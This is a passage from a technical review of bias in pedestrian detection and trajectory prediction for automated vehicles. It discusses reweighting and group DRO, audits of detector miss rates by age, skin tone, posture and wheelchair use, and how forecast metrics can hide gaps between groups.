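The simplest way to change the objective is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's share, so that every group counts equally. In the curb example with no visible cane, the model would then predict 35% for everyone. The error would add 0.13 nats of loss per blind pedestrian instead of 0.72, but it would now also add 0.17 nats per sighted pedestrian, and average loss would rise from 0.336 to 0.496. The car would probably brake for many people who didn't intend to cross. If the input shows the cane, equal weights needn't have this effect, because the model can make a separate prediction for each group.

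Another popular scheme, by Kamiran and Calders, weights each combination of group and outcome:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

It aims to remove any statistical link between group and outcome, which makes sense if that link reflects past discrimination, but at the curb the link is real. Blind pedestrians who step out would get a weight of 0.175 and those who wait about 2.24, so only 10.5% of blind pedestrians in the weighted data would step out. Even a model that always detected the cane would repeat the original mistake, because it would learn to predict a 10.5% chance of stepping out for people who carry one.

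Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured this effect in simulations. In one condition, a group made up 20% of the data and had an event rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. The weights narrowed the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group. That group's rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The simulations used correct labels. If a group's cases had been under-recorded, the same weights might have partly corrected the error.

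### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the average loss in group g. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm for training such models that keeps a weight for each group. At each step, the algorithm shifts weight toward groups with high loss, then updates the parameters using the new weights.

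They compared ordinary training, inverse-frequency weighting and group DRO on three tasks. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, it has to recognize blond hair, which is rare among the men in the data. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. The table gives accuracy on test data.

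| Task | Smallest group in training | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: weighted | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ordinary | Average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

These results depend on regularization, meaning measures that stop a model from fitting its training data perfectly. A large network can memorize every training example, so that every group's training loss is close to zero and there is no worst group left to improve. Without extra regularization, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group in CelebA. With a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 86.7% while ordinary training fell to 37.8%. On MultiNLI the penalty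 didn't help, but stopping training early did. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyzes a related effect, in which reweighting matters early in training for networks large enough to memorize their data.

Group DRO can't make up for a missing cue. At a curb with no visible cane, it would lead the model to predict 50% for everyone, because only that prediction gives both groups the same loss, 0.693 nats. It can also treat a group as badly served when the group's behavior is just hard to predict. Even if the model is given the cane as a cue and predicts the correct probability for each group, the loss is still 0.673 nats for blind pedestrians and 0.325 for sighted ones. The prediction for sighted pedestrians could then drift from 10% to 45% without changing the worst group's loss.

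Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example, which driving datasets rarely have for people with canes or walkers. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this by training one model, then training a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that JTT's accuracy for the worst group was 86.7% in Waterbirds and 81.1% in CelebA, somewhat below group DRO. JTT still uses group labels in the validation data, which developers use to choose a model's settings.

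Hashimoto and colleagues' version of DRO needs no group labels. It ignores examples with loss below a threshold and puts extra weight on those above it. This protects any group whose members all have high loss, but in the curb example the high-loss cases are the people who step out, and 94% of those people are sighted. In trajectory prediction, *AMD* (2025) notes that which cases are identified as rare can depend on which model's errors are used, and that improving forecasts for rare behavior often worsens forecasts for common behavior.

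That trade-off can be avoided. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) changed the training loss to emphasize safety. The average error along the forecast path fell from 0.210 to 0.190 meters, and the number of forecasts with an average error above one meter fell from 247 to 161. These figures don't show which pedestrians benefited.

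In a harder test, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several correction methods with very little data and made the small groups scarce in the validation set as well. Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and the other conventional baseline. The most consistent method adds altered training images that break the misleading correlation. But with so few minority examples in the validation set, choosing a model's settings became unreliable. Developers with a few dozen wheelchair users in their data would face the same difficulty, whichever method they chose.

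### An audit of next-location prediction

Instead of changing the weights, researchers can collect data from different people. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mind the Gaps* after auditing a model that predicts where people will go next. The model used phone location data from about 4.9 million people in Texas between January and mid-April 2021. A prediction counted as correct if the person visited at least one of the model's top 20 places in the following week.

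The data didn't include anyone's race or ethnicity. The team inferred each person's home area from where their phone was at night and took that area's racial makeup from the census. They then estimated the accuracy for group g as

z_g = Σ_r (n_r p_{g,r} a_r) / Σ_r (n_r p_{g,r})

where n_r is the number of users in area r, p_{g,r} is the group's share of its population, and a_r is the model's accuracy there. The estimates were 39.0% for White users, 35.5% for Hispanic users, 34.6% for Asian users and 33.5% for Black users.

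This calculation assumes that the phone users in each area are a random sample of its residents, and that the model is equally accurate for every group within an area. It therefore measures how accuracy varies between areas with different populations, but can't detect gaps between groups within the same area. When the team used whole counties instead of ZIP code areas, the gap between White and Black users shrank from 5.5 to 3.2 points. Part of the gap may also come from noise, as Chen and colleagues define it. The model was often more accurate in suburbs than in city centers, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the many nearby places a person in a dense area might visit.

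For the sampling experiment, they moved to a single county and built up the training data in batches of 1,000 users. The chance of choosing a user from group g depended on a weight:

w_g ∝ [z_g × (x_g + 1)]^(−β)

Here z_g is the group's current accuracy and x_g is the number of its members already in the training data. Setting β to 0 gives every user the same chance, while a high β strongly favors groups with low accuracy or few members. At β = 100, the highest value reported in the final results, a group gets about 2.7 times the weight of another group if its product of z_g and x_g is 1% lower.

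According to the paper's summary, this targeted sampling cut the total disparity, the sum of the accuracy gaps between all pairs of groups, by up to 40%. The benefit depended on the model. For the model from the audit, targeted sampling reduced the disparity after the last batch by 37%, from 25.19 points to 15.77. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 48.1% for the group labeled Black and from 45.0% to 47.4% for the group labeled Asian, while overall accuracy stayed at about 50%. For a second model, a transformer, the disparity fell by only 8%, from 21.23 points to 19.62. Too few examples may therefore explain much of the first model's disparity but little of the second's.

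The group labels in this experiment are even less direct than those in the audit. An algorithm sorted users into four clusters by their movement patterns and sized the clusters to match the census shares of the four racial groups. The "Black" cluster contains people who move in similar ways, and nobody checked how many of them are Black. Kumar and colleagues find it encouraging that the White and Hispanic clusters had the highest accuracy, as in the statewide audit, though the Asian and Black clusters swapped places. The experiment is good evidence that targeted sampling can narrow accuracy gaps between people with different movement patterns, but much weaker evidence that it narrows gaps between racial groups.

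## What audits of pedestrian detection found

A disparity audit compares a model's error across groups of people. Kumar and colleagues had to infer people's groups from where their phones were at night. Pedestrian detection is easier to audit because the people are visible. Auditors can label everyone in a set of street photographs, run a detector on the photographs and count how many people in each group it misses.

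### What counts as finding a pedestrian

Annotators draw a box around each person, and the detector returns boxes of its own, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Auditors compare the two using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

The audits usually count a person as found if the detector's box and the labeled box have an IoU (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) above 50%. This is a loose standard. A box of the right size can be nearly a third of its width off to one side and still pass, as can a box that covers only the upper 51% of the body. At a threshold of 75%, the sideways error can be no more than a seventh of the width.

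Auditors then calculate each group's miss rate, the share of its members the detector fails to find, and subtract one group's rate from another's to get the gap in percentage points.

The miss rate ignores false alarms, so a detector that covered every image in boxes would have a very low miss rate. The rate also depends on how confident a detector must be in a box for it to count. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested YOLOv12-X, a recent general-purpose detector. It missed 5.5% of pedestrians when every box counted, but 51.3% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 did. The gap between people standing with their legs together and other pedestrians grew from 4.6 to 15.7 points, so two audits of the same detector can report very different gaps if they use different confidence thresholds.

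Average precision measures a detector without choosing a single confidence threshold. As the threshold falls, a detector finds more people, but more of its boxes are wrong. Average precision combines the share of correct boxes across the whole range of thresholds into one score, with 100% as the best possible. The score still depends on the IoU threshold, and the choice of that threshold made a large difference in the first well-known audit.

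### The first audits

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well detectors find lighter- and darker-skinned people in BDD100K, the US driving dataset. The skin-tone labels followed the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to predict how easily skin burns in the sun. The researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because even the same annotator labeled smaller ones inconsistently.

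At an IoU threshold of 75%, the average precision of eight models was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At 50%, the figures were 92.0% and 91.4%. The models apparently found both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

Even the larger gap is uncertain, because the test images contained only 100 darker-skinned people. The researchers estimated that a model's score for this group could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. But they saw the same pattern in the larger set of training images, and removing partly hidden people from the test didn't close the gap. The gap reversed in night images, but those showed only 15 darker-skinned people.

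They also tried giving darker-skinned people three times the usual weight in training. Average precision at the 75% threshold rose for both groups, from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people and from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people, but the gap narrowed by only about a point.

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) looked at age and gender instead, using the published results of 33 detection methods on photographs of people in streets and other urban places. Twenty-seven of the methods missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 best. Those 24 missed children at about 1.4 times the rate for adults. Most methods also missed women slightly more often than men, but that difference was not statistically significant.

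Only 7% of the 589 boxes in this test, about 41, showed children. Brandão's significance test for age (p = 0.043) compared the results of the 33 methods, which were all tested on the same few children. It is evidence that the methods tended to perform similarly on those children, but much weaker evidence about children in general. Only two of the methods were deep neural networks, the technology that detectors now use.

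### Children and adults in eight newer detectors

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), later published in a journal as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports a much larger audit. It tested eight neural detectors on 8,311 street images from CityPersons, the day and night sets of EuroCity Persons, and part of BDD100K. The first four detectors in the table below find many kinds of objects, while the other four specialize in pedestrians. Two annotators labeled people by age and gender, and a third person settled disagreements. The audit included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing blocking them from view, which left 19,524 adults and 591 children.

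| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 29.97 | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.44 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.85 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 12.95 | 1.4 |
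| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.56 | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 | 1.8 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults in every dataset. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so one unusual model or city is unlikely to explain it.

An overall miss rate would hide most of the gap between children and adults. Faster R-CNN missed 154 of the 591 children, but its overall miss rate was 5.9%, less than a percentage point above its rate for adults.

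The table also shows why a small gap is a poor goal in itself. CSP has the smallest gap and the lowest ratio, yet it misses half of all children. Faster R-CNN misses children five times as often as adults but finds about three quarters of the children, so a child is much safer with it even though it looks less fair. The best method in Brandão's 2019 test also missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it found more of them than the runner-up did.

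At night, average miss rates rose from 18.80% to 37.72% for adults and from 41.25% to 63.20% for children. The gap grew from 22.45 to 25.48 points, and Li and colleagues conclude that darkness worsens the bias against children, but the evidence for that is thin. The night-time percentages for children are all multiples of 1/71, so only 71 children appeared in those images, and a single detector's rate could easily be off by 11 points. The gap shrank at night for three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors, which missed more than 60% of adults as well. The data do show that detectors miss more people of every age in the dark, and that they miss children more often than adults even in daylight. The results for rain are weaker still because they are based on only 20 children.

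The effect of darkness is clearer in the gender results. Overall, the detectors missed 20.32% of men and 21.52% of women, which was not a significant difference. By day the rates were almost identical. At night the detectors missed 33.20% of men and 36.57% of women, and all eight missed women more often, six of them significantly. In EuroCity Persons, the daytime half showed no significant gender difference, but every detector did worse on women in the night half.

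These figures cover only people whom annotators could label, who may be easier to detect. The audit has 20,115 age labels but only 16,070 gender labels. If everyone with a gender label also had an age label, the published rates imply that Faster R-CNN missed about 4% of the people with a gender label and 13% of those whose gender the annotators couldn't tell. The gender comparison leaves out this second group.

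### How a skin-tone gap appeared and disappeared

Many people know this audit for its result on skin tone. King's College London's press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (August 2023) reported that detectors were just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians than for dark-skinned ones. It gave the shortage of dark-skinned people in training images as a major cause.

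The final version of the study reports average miss rates of 30.15% for light-skinned people and 29.71% for dark-skinned people, a difference that is not statistically significant. Three detectors missed a significantly higher share of light-skinned people. At night, the detectors missed 47.17% of light-skinned people and 44.01% of dark-skinned people, although the press release had warned of greater danger to dark-skinned pedestrians at night.

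Comparing the results of an earlier version with the final ones shows where the gap went. The table gives miss rates in dry weather.

| Detector | Light skin, earlier | Dark skin, earlier | Light skin, final | Dark skin, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50% | 33.68% | 4.19% | 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 8.77% | 33.16% | 6.56% | 3.81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.74% | 2.95% | 4.59% | 2.60% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.04% | 2.78% | 3.93% | 2.60% |
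| ALFNet | 34.66% | 36.98% | 34.90% | 36.92% |
| CSP | 52.90% | 57.12% | 53.05% | 57.02% |
| MGAN | 44.48% | 47.92% | 44.68% | 47.83% |
| PRNet | 51.59% | 52.95% | 51.99% | 52.86% |
| Average | 26.08% | 33.44% | 25.49% | 25.89% |

Results for six of the eight detectors barely changed. The other two, YOLOX and RetinaNet, had accounted for nearly nine tenths of the earlier gap, and their miss rates for dark-skinned people fell from about 33% to less than 4%. New skin-tone labels would have affected all eight detectors, so the cause must be how the researchers ran those two or processed their output, but the tables don't show what went wrong.

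There was already reason to doubt the earlier figures. Faster R-CNN missed fewer than 3% of the same dark-skinned people, and Wilson and colleagues had found almost no difference on BDD100K at the 50% threshold. But the earlier version generalized from two outliers, YOLOX and RetinaNet, and warned that one-stage detectors, the fast type to which both belong, discriminate against dark-skinned pedestrians. The introduction to the final version still lists skin tone among the significant biases, then reports no large difference.

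The literature has been slow to reflect newer findings. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) says earlier research showed that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often. In 2025, Khoshkdahan and colleagues cited Wilson's audit as finding 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. But that number matches a result for all lighting conditions, and the darker-skinned group scored higher at night.

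Results were similar for a newer detector, YOLO11, on ordinary photographs. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested it before using it to label people in a huge image collection. YOLO11 found about 82 to 83% of people across demographic groups, and the small differences ran in opposite directions in the two test datasets. It did slightly better on darker skin tones. Together, these audits offer little evidence of a large skin-tone gap in whether detectors find people. There may still be a gap in how accurately they place the boxes, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Wilson's small sample.

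### Do detectors miss children because they are small?

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size. Detectors perform poorly on small bounding boxes, and the researchers' plots of box sizes showed that children tended to have small boxes, as did the people the detectors missed.

Children's smaller size is a plausible reason detectors miss them more often than adults, but it's unclear how much of the gap it explains. A direct test would compare children and adults whose bounding boxes are the same height in pixels. If detectors missed both equally often, size would be enough to explain the gap. Brandão partly controlled for size by using only people near the camera, and the gap remained. But a nearby child still has a smaller box than an adult at the same distance, so size could have contributed there too. Brandão suggests that detectors also miss children because they are rare in the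 data and because they run, play and bend down more than adults do.

If size fully explains the difference in detection between children and adults, a defender of the detectors could argue that they treat both groups alike, because they miss anyone who takes up few pixels. That would be a fair reply to the charge that developers neglected to collect pictures of children.

It is a poor reply to a safety concern, because a car has to react at a certain distance in meters. A child has to be about 30% closer than an adult to look equally tall in the image, as with the size filter in the dataset audit. If a detector finds the adult at 40 meters, it finds the child at about 28, which at 50 km/h is about 0.85 seconds later. The child bears this extra risk whatever its cause, and developers can reduce it by using a higher-resolution camera or making the car drive more slowly.

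The remedy depends on why detectors miss children. If the image has too few pixels to tell a distant child from a trash can, adding more images of children to the training data won't help much, and the car needs a sharper camera or a lower speed. If detectors miss children because of how they move, more training examples of children running and crouching should help.

### Posture and hidden legs

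Khoshkdahan and colleagues did check whether size explained their results, but they studied posture rather than age. They used 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons images, with 17 joints on each body marked by annotators. Software used the joints to work out whether a person's legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent. The annotations also recorded which way the person was facing. The team then tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12.

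At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with straight legs close together than for people whose legs were apart or bent. It was 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for people with a bent elbow. For people seen from the side, it was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away.

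Two of these groups matter to drivers because people with their legs together are often waiting at a crossing, and people seen from the side are often walking across the road. The differences are moderate, however, and with nearly 200,000 people even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the researchers also calculated effect sizes. For every posture, the average effect size was below 0.2, their threshold for a medium effect.

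When the researchers repeated the analysis with only people taller than 110 pixels, the average gaps changed by at most 1.4 points and none changed direction. Size therefore explains little of the effect of posture. The rarity of some postures doesn't seem to explain all of it either. Three quarters of the people had straight elbows, but detectors missed them more often than people with a bent elbow. A bent arm may make a person's outline easier to recognize.

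Hidden joints had a much larger effect. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. These figures don't isolate single joints, because a parked car that hides someone's ankles often hides their knees too. They suggest that detectors rely heavily on legs. This could be a problem for people whose legs are behind a walker or wheelchair frame, but the researchers didn't label mobility aids.

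Further training of the small version of YOLOv12 on CityPersons, a dataset of street images of pedestrians, reduced the gaps for legs, elbows and hidden joints. But at the same 0.25 threshold, the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, and the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. Cascade R-CNN missed only 5.6% of people and had the smallest gaps overall.

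### Wheelchair users and synthetic images

Driving datasets contain too few wheelchair users for audits like these. For *WheelPose*, Huang and colleagues instead took 2,464 images from 84 YouTube videos of wheelchair users in activities such as talking, dancing and playing sports. They used the images to test a model that detects people and then estimates their pose (the position of joints such as the wrists and ankles).

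Before fine-tuning, the model's average precision for detecting wheelchair users was 35.2%, averaged over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%. Fine-tuning it on 70,000 computer-generated images, most of which showed virtual people in wheelchairs against various backgrounds, raised that score to 69.5%. Its average precision for joint positions rose from 63.1% to 67.9%.

Much of the first improvement came from more accurate bounding boxes. Average precision rose from 71.5% to 90.8% at the loose 50% overlap threshold, and from 28.5% to 82.8% at the 75% threshold. The original model often detected a wheelchair user but drew a box that cut off part of the body. It missed some people altogether, including a wheelchair dancer.

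Including wheelchairs in the synthetic images made the difference. When the team fine-tuned the same model on a similar number of synthetic images of people without wheelchairs, its detection score for wheelchair users fell slightly, to 31.0%. This is much like the harm Treviranus described from adding more data of the wrong kind.

The extra training also introduced mistakes. The new model sometimes detected a person in an empty wheelchair, and grocery carts could cause errors in its pose estimates. When a wheelchair user had no legs, it predicted legs where they would normally be. It located 76% more ankles than before but 19% fewer hips, a drop the researchers attributed to the wheelchair blocking the view.

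*WheelPose* is strong evidence that synthetic images can help a model recognize wheelchair users, but it doesn't measure the gap in performance between wheelchair users and other people, because the test set had no matching images of people without wheelchairs. The virtual users are also less varied than they look. The researchers excluded recorded movements with a lot of leg motion, then fixed each virtual person's legs to the chair, adding only small random rotations. Nobody in the synthetic images pushes along with their feet, so the method leaves out people like Treviranus's friend unless someone knows that such users exist and adds them.

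### From test images to cars

All of these detectors are research models. According to Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, carmakers don't publish details of their detection software. In a King's College London press release, Zhang argued that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems, so one "can be quite sure" that their software has the same biases. Even if they do build on those systems, their software may not have the same biases. Miss rates for children ranged from 26% to 61% among the eight detectors in Li's audit, and a company's additional training could raise or lower them.

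A car's camera also captures a pedestrian in more than one frame, but detection errors are not independent from frame to frame. Whatever caused a miss in one frame, such as poor light or an odd posture, is usually still there in the next. If the errors were independent, Faster R-CNN would miss a child in five frames in a row about 0.12% of the time. The true rate must lie between 0.12% and 26%, the miss rate for a single frame, and audits of single images can't narrow that range.

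Many automated vehicles also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and doesn't depend on daylight. Brandão notes that lidar data can be imbalanced too. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites a study in which detectors that used thermal images generalized poorly because of imbalanced data. That paper's own tests concern a later step, in which a language model decides whether to yield to a pedestrian.

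Tests of production cars avoid some of these problems because they measure whether the whole vehicle stops. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers systems that detect a person in or near the car's path and can brake without the driver. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the tested cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions in 2025, up from zero in 2019. High-visibility clothing helped in some cases, but in others the car failed to detect the pedestrian at all.

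The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, found equally large differences between cars. For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h toward an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road, varying its clothes and the street lighting. Zino reports the results in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*: the Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the mannequin wore clothing with reflective material. Although a safety vest is meant to make a road worker easier to see, it could therefore make the worker an atypical person for these two cars.

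These tests measure differences in clothing and lighting but provide little evidence about age. In IIHS's *Front crash prevention* program, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight, while adult-sized dummies appear in the dark. The scenarios differ in lighting and visibility as well as dummy size, so their results can't show whether a car is worse at stopping for children. The program also never tests a child-sized dummy at night, the condition in which the detectors in Li's study missed the most children.

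## What audits of motion prediction found

Once a car has detected a pedestrian, it has to predict where that person will go. Researchers who study this with footage from a car's camera start with tracks, each a series of boxes that annotators drew around one person, one per frame. The model receives the first boxes in a track and predicts the rest, and the researchers compare its predictions with where the person went.

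In the main audit, each model receives 0.5 seconds of movement and predicts the next 1.5 seconds. At 30 frames per second, the input is 15 boxes and the output is 45. A car traveling at 50 km/h covers about 21 meters in those 1.5 seconds. Studies that track people's positions on the ground usually use longer periods. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026), for example, follows a standard protocol of 3.2 seconds observed and 4.8 seconds predicted.

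The input is just the coordinates of the boxes, which give a model the size of each box and how it moves, but no direct information about a person's age or whether they carry a cane. Like the model in the curb example, it may have to make one prediction for two groups because its input doesn't distinguish them.

### How to score a forecast

The usual score for footage from a car is mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between predicted and true box coordinates:

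MSE = average of (y − ŷ)²

Here y is a true coordinate in pixels and ŷ is the predicted one. Squaring the error gives large misses far more weight. A miss of 10 pixels counts as 100 and a miss of 100 pixels counts as 10,000, so one very bad forecast can outweigh dozens of fairly good ones.

Squaring also makes differences between groups look larger. A group whose MSE is 217% higher than another's has 3.17 times the MSE, but only about 1.8 times the typical error in pixels (the square root of the MSE).

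Studies that use positions on the ground prefer two simpler scores. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over all T predicted steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖y_t − ŷ_t‖

FDE = ‖y_T − ŷ_T‖

If a model expects someone to keep walking at 1.4 meters per second but the person stops at once, the final displacement error (FDE) after 1.5 seconds is 2.1 meters, and the average displacement error (ADE) is about half that.

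### Credit for the best of 20 guesses

A pedestrian at a corner might go either way, so many models generate several forecasts. Researchers often have such a model produce 20 and score only the one closest to what happened, a method called best-of-20 scoring. This avoids penalizing a model for forecasting a left turn that the person could easily have made, but a driver or driving software must act before anyone can tell which forecast was best.

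Best-of-20 scoring can make a model look much more accurate than its individual forecasts are. If each forecast independently has a 10% chance of being close enough to be useful, the chance that at least one of 20 is close enough is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This scoring can also hide a gap between groups. If the chance per forecast is 40% for adults and 20% for children, the best-of-20 success rates are almost 100% and 98.8%, so the model looks nearly as reliable for children as for adults, even though each forecast for a child is half as likely to be close enough.

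Yoo, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Prediction of Child Pedestrian Trajectories Using Trajectory Unified Transformer (TUTR) Models*, provide a real example of what the simple scores leave out. They trained a model on 1,351 tracks of children from Korean videos of risky behavior near schools, and generated 30 forecasts per track in testing. ADE hardly varied with the behavior. It was 3.53 for walking in a driveway and 3.61 for suddenly appearing in the road. But the team also reported Brier-ADE, which adds a penalty when the model gave a low probability p to the forecast:

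Brier-ADE = ADE + (1 − p)²

The penalty was 0.04 for driveway walking and 0.60 for sudden appearances, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 80% and 23%. The model could apparently produce a similarly accurate path for a child running out, but gave that path a low probability. A car that planned for the most probable path could have ignored it. The children in the videos were reenacting the behavior, and Yoo and colleagues had no adults for comparison, so these results aren't evidence that children are harder to predict than adults.

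A fairer score would judge the whole set of forecasts. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* reports that researchers have proposed measuring whether the set covers what people do and how many of its forecasts are realistic, as well as likelihood, which rewards a model for giving high probability to what then happened. However, ADE and FDE are still the dominant metrics.

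### Errors by age in three datasets

Bae and Xu (2022), in *Discovering and Understanding Algorithmic Biases in Autonomous Pedestrian Trajectory Predictions*, tested whether two well-regarded models performed differently depending on pedestrians' age and gender. They reported that both models did worse on children and elderly people than on other adults, and about equally well on men and women. Xu and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges*, extended this work in a report for a US Department of Transportation program.

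The first model, BiTraP, estimates where a person is heading and then fills in the path. Xu and Wang used two versions of it. BiTraP-D makes a single forecast, while BiTraP-NP makes 20 and is scored on the most accurate one. The second model, SGNet, estimates a series of intermediate goals instead of one destination. They used the SGNet version that makes a single forecast.

The audit tested the models on three datasets: JAAD, which comes mostly from the Ukrainian city of Kremenchuk, PIE, from Toronto, and TITAN, from Tokyo. JAAD has age and gender labels for only about 648 of its 2,580 pedestrians, mainly those near the camera. TITAN has labels for age but not gender. The audit counted people under 15 as children and those 65 or over as elderly. The table shows which age group had the highest mean error and, where the report's text gives the figure, how much higher that error was than the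 error for adults.

| Model | JAAD | PIE | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiTraP-D | Children (+23%) | Children (+217%) | Children (+25%) |
| SGNet | Children | Children (+254%) | Elderly |
| BiTraP-NP | Adults | Children | Elderly |

Children fared worst in six of the nine comparisons. But the two very large gaps both come from PIE, where both models were tested on the same few children, so they are not independent evidence. One unusual scene could have raised both figures. The BiTraP-D gaps on the other two datasets are modest, equivalent to about 11 or 12% more error in pixels.

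The results for elderly people differ by dataset. On PIE and TITAN, all three models were significantly less accurate for elderly people than for adults, and SGNet's mean error on PIE was about 42% higher for elderly people. But on JAAD, all three models were more accurate for elderly people than for adults. Xu and Wang suspected that incomplete labels were the cause and retrained the models using only labeled pedestrians, but the result remained. They then attributed it to statistical noise and peculiarities of the JAAD sample.

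That may be right, but the same explanation could apply to the gaps they did expect. Elderly people in the JAAD footage may also have been easier to predict, because someone who walks slowly and steadily covers less ground in 1.5 seconds, which leaves less room for error. Without a reason to trust two of the datasets over the third, the fair conclusion is that these models do worse on elderly people in some datasets and better in others.

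The report's summary also mentions disability, but its results cover only age and gender. The report outlines a method for reducing the gaps but reports no test of it.

### Are the children just closer to the camera?

The audit measured errors in pixels, which are a poor guide to errors in meters. The closer people are to a camera, the more pixels a given distance covers. Suppose a model's forecasts are half a meter too far to the left for two pedestrians, one 10 meters from the camera and the other 40. The error in pixels is four times as large for the nearer pedestrian, and the squared error is 16 times as large.

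Rasouli (2023), in *A Novel Benchmarking Paradigm and a Scale- and Motion-Aware Model*, measured how much this matters for BiTraP on PIE, using the same split of 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. He grouped the tracks by the height of the person's box and also calculated a scaled error by dividing the squared error by the box's area.

| Height of box in pixels | Mean squared error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|
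| Under 50 | 134 | 0.220 |
| 50–80 | 158 | 0.097 |
| 80–100 | 361 | 0.118 |
| 100–150 | 538 | 0.088 |
| 150–200 | 661 | 0.054 |
| 200–300 | 852 | 0.036 |
| Over 300 | 1,633 | 0.029 |

The error for the tallest group is 12 times that for the shortest, but scaling nearly reverses the order. BiTraP's mean squared error was also much higher when the car turned (3,492) than when it drove straight ahead (383), because a turn moves everyone across the image.

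An age gap in pixel error could therefore arise just because the children were closer to the camera or the car turned more often near them. The way people were labeled makes the first explanation quite likely. Xu and Wang suggest that annotators may have marked distant people of uncertain age as adults. If so, the adult group contains more distant people, who have small pixel errors, and the children are mostly those near enough to recognize.

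In Rasouli's test, BiTraP's error averaged about 511 over all tracks. For height alone to raise the error for children to 3.17 times that level, nearly all their boxes would have to be over 300 pixels tall, which is implausible because children are shorter. For turning alone to do so, the car would have to be turning in about 40% of the children's tracks, compared with 4% of all tracks. So neither factor easily explains the whole PIE gap, though the two together might. If errors on other datasets behave as they do on PIE, turning in only 8% of the children's tracks would be enough to produce a 25% gap.

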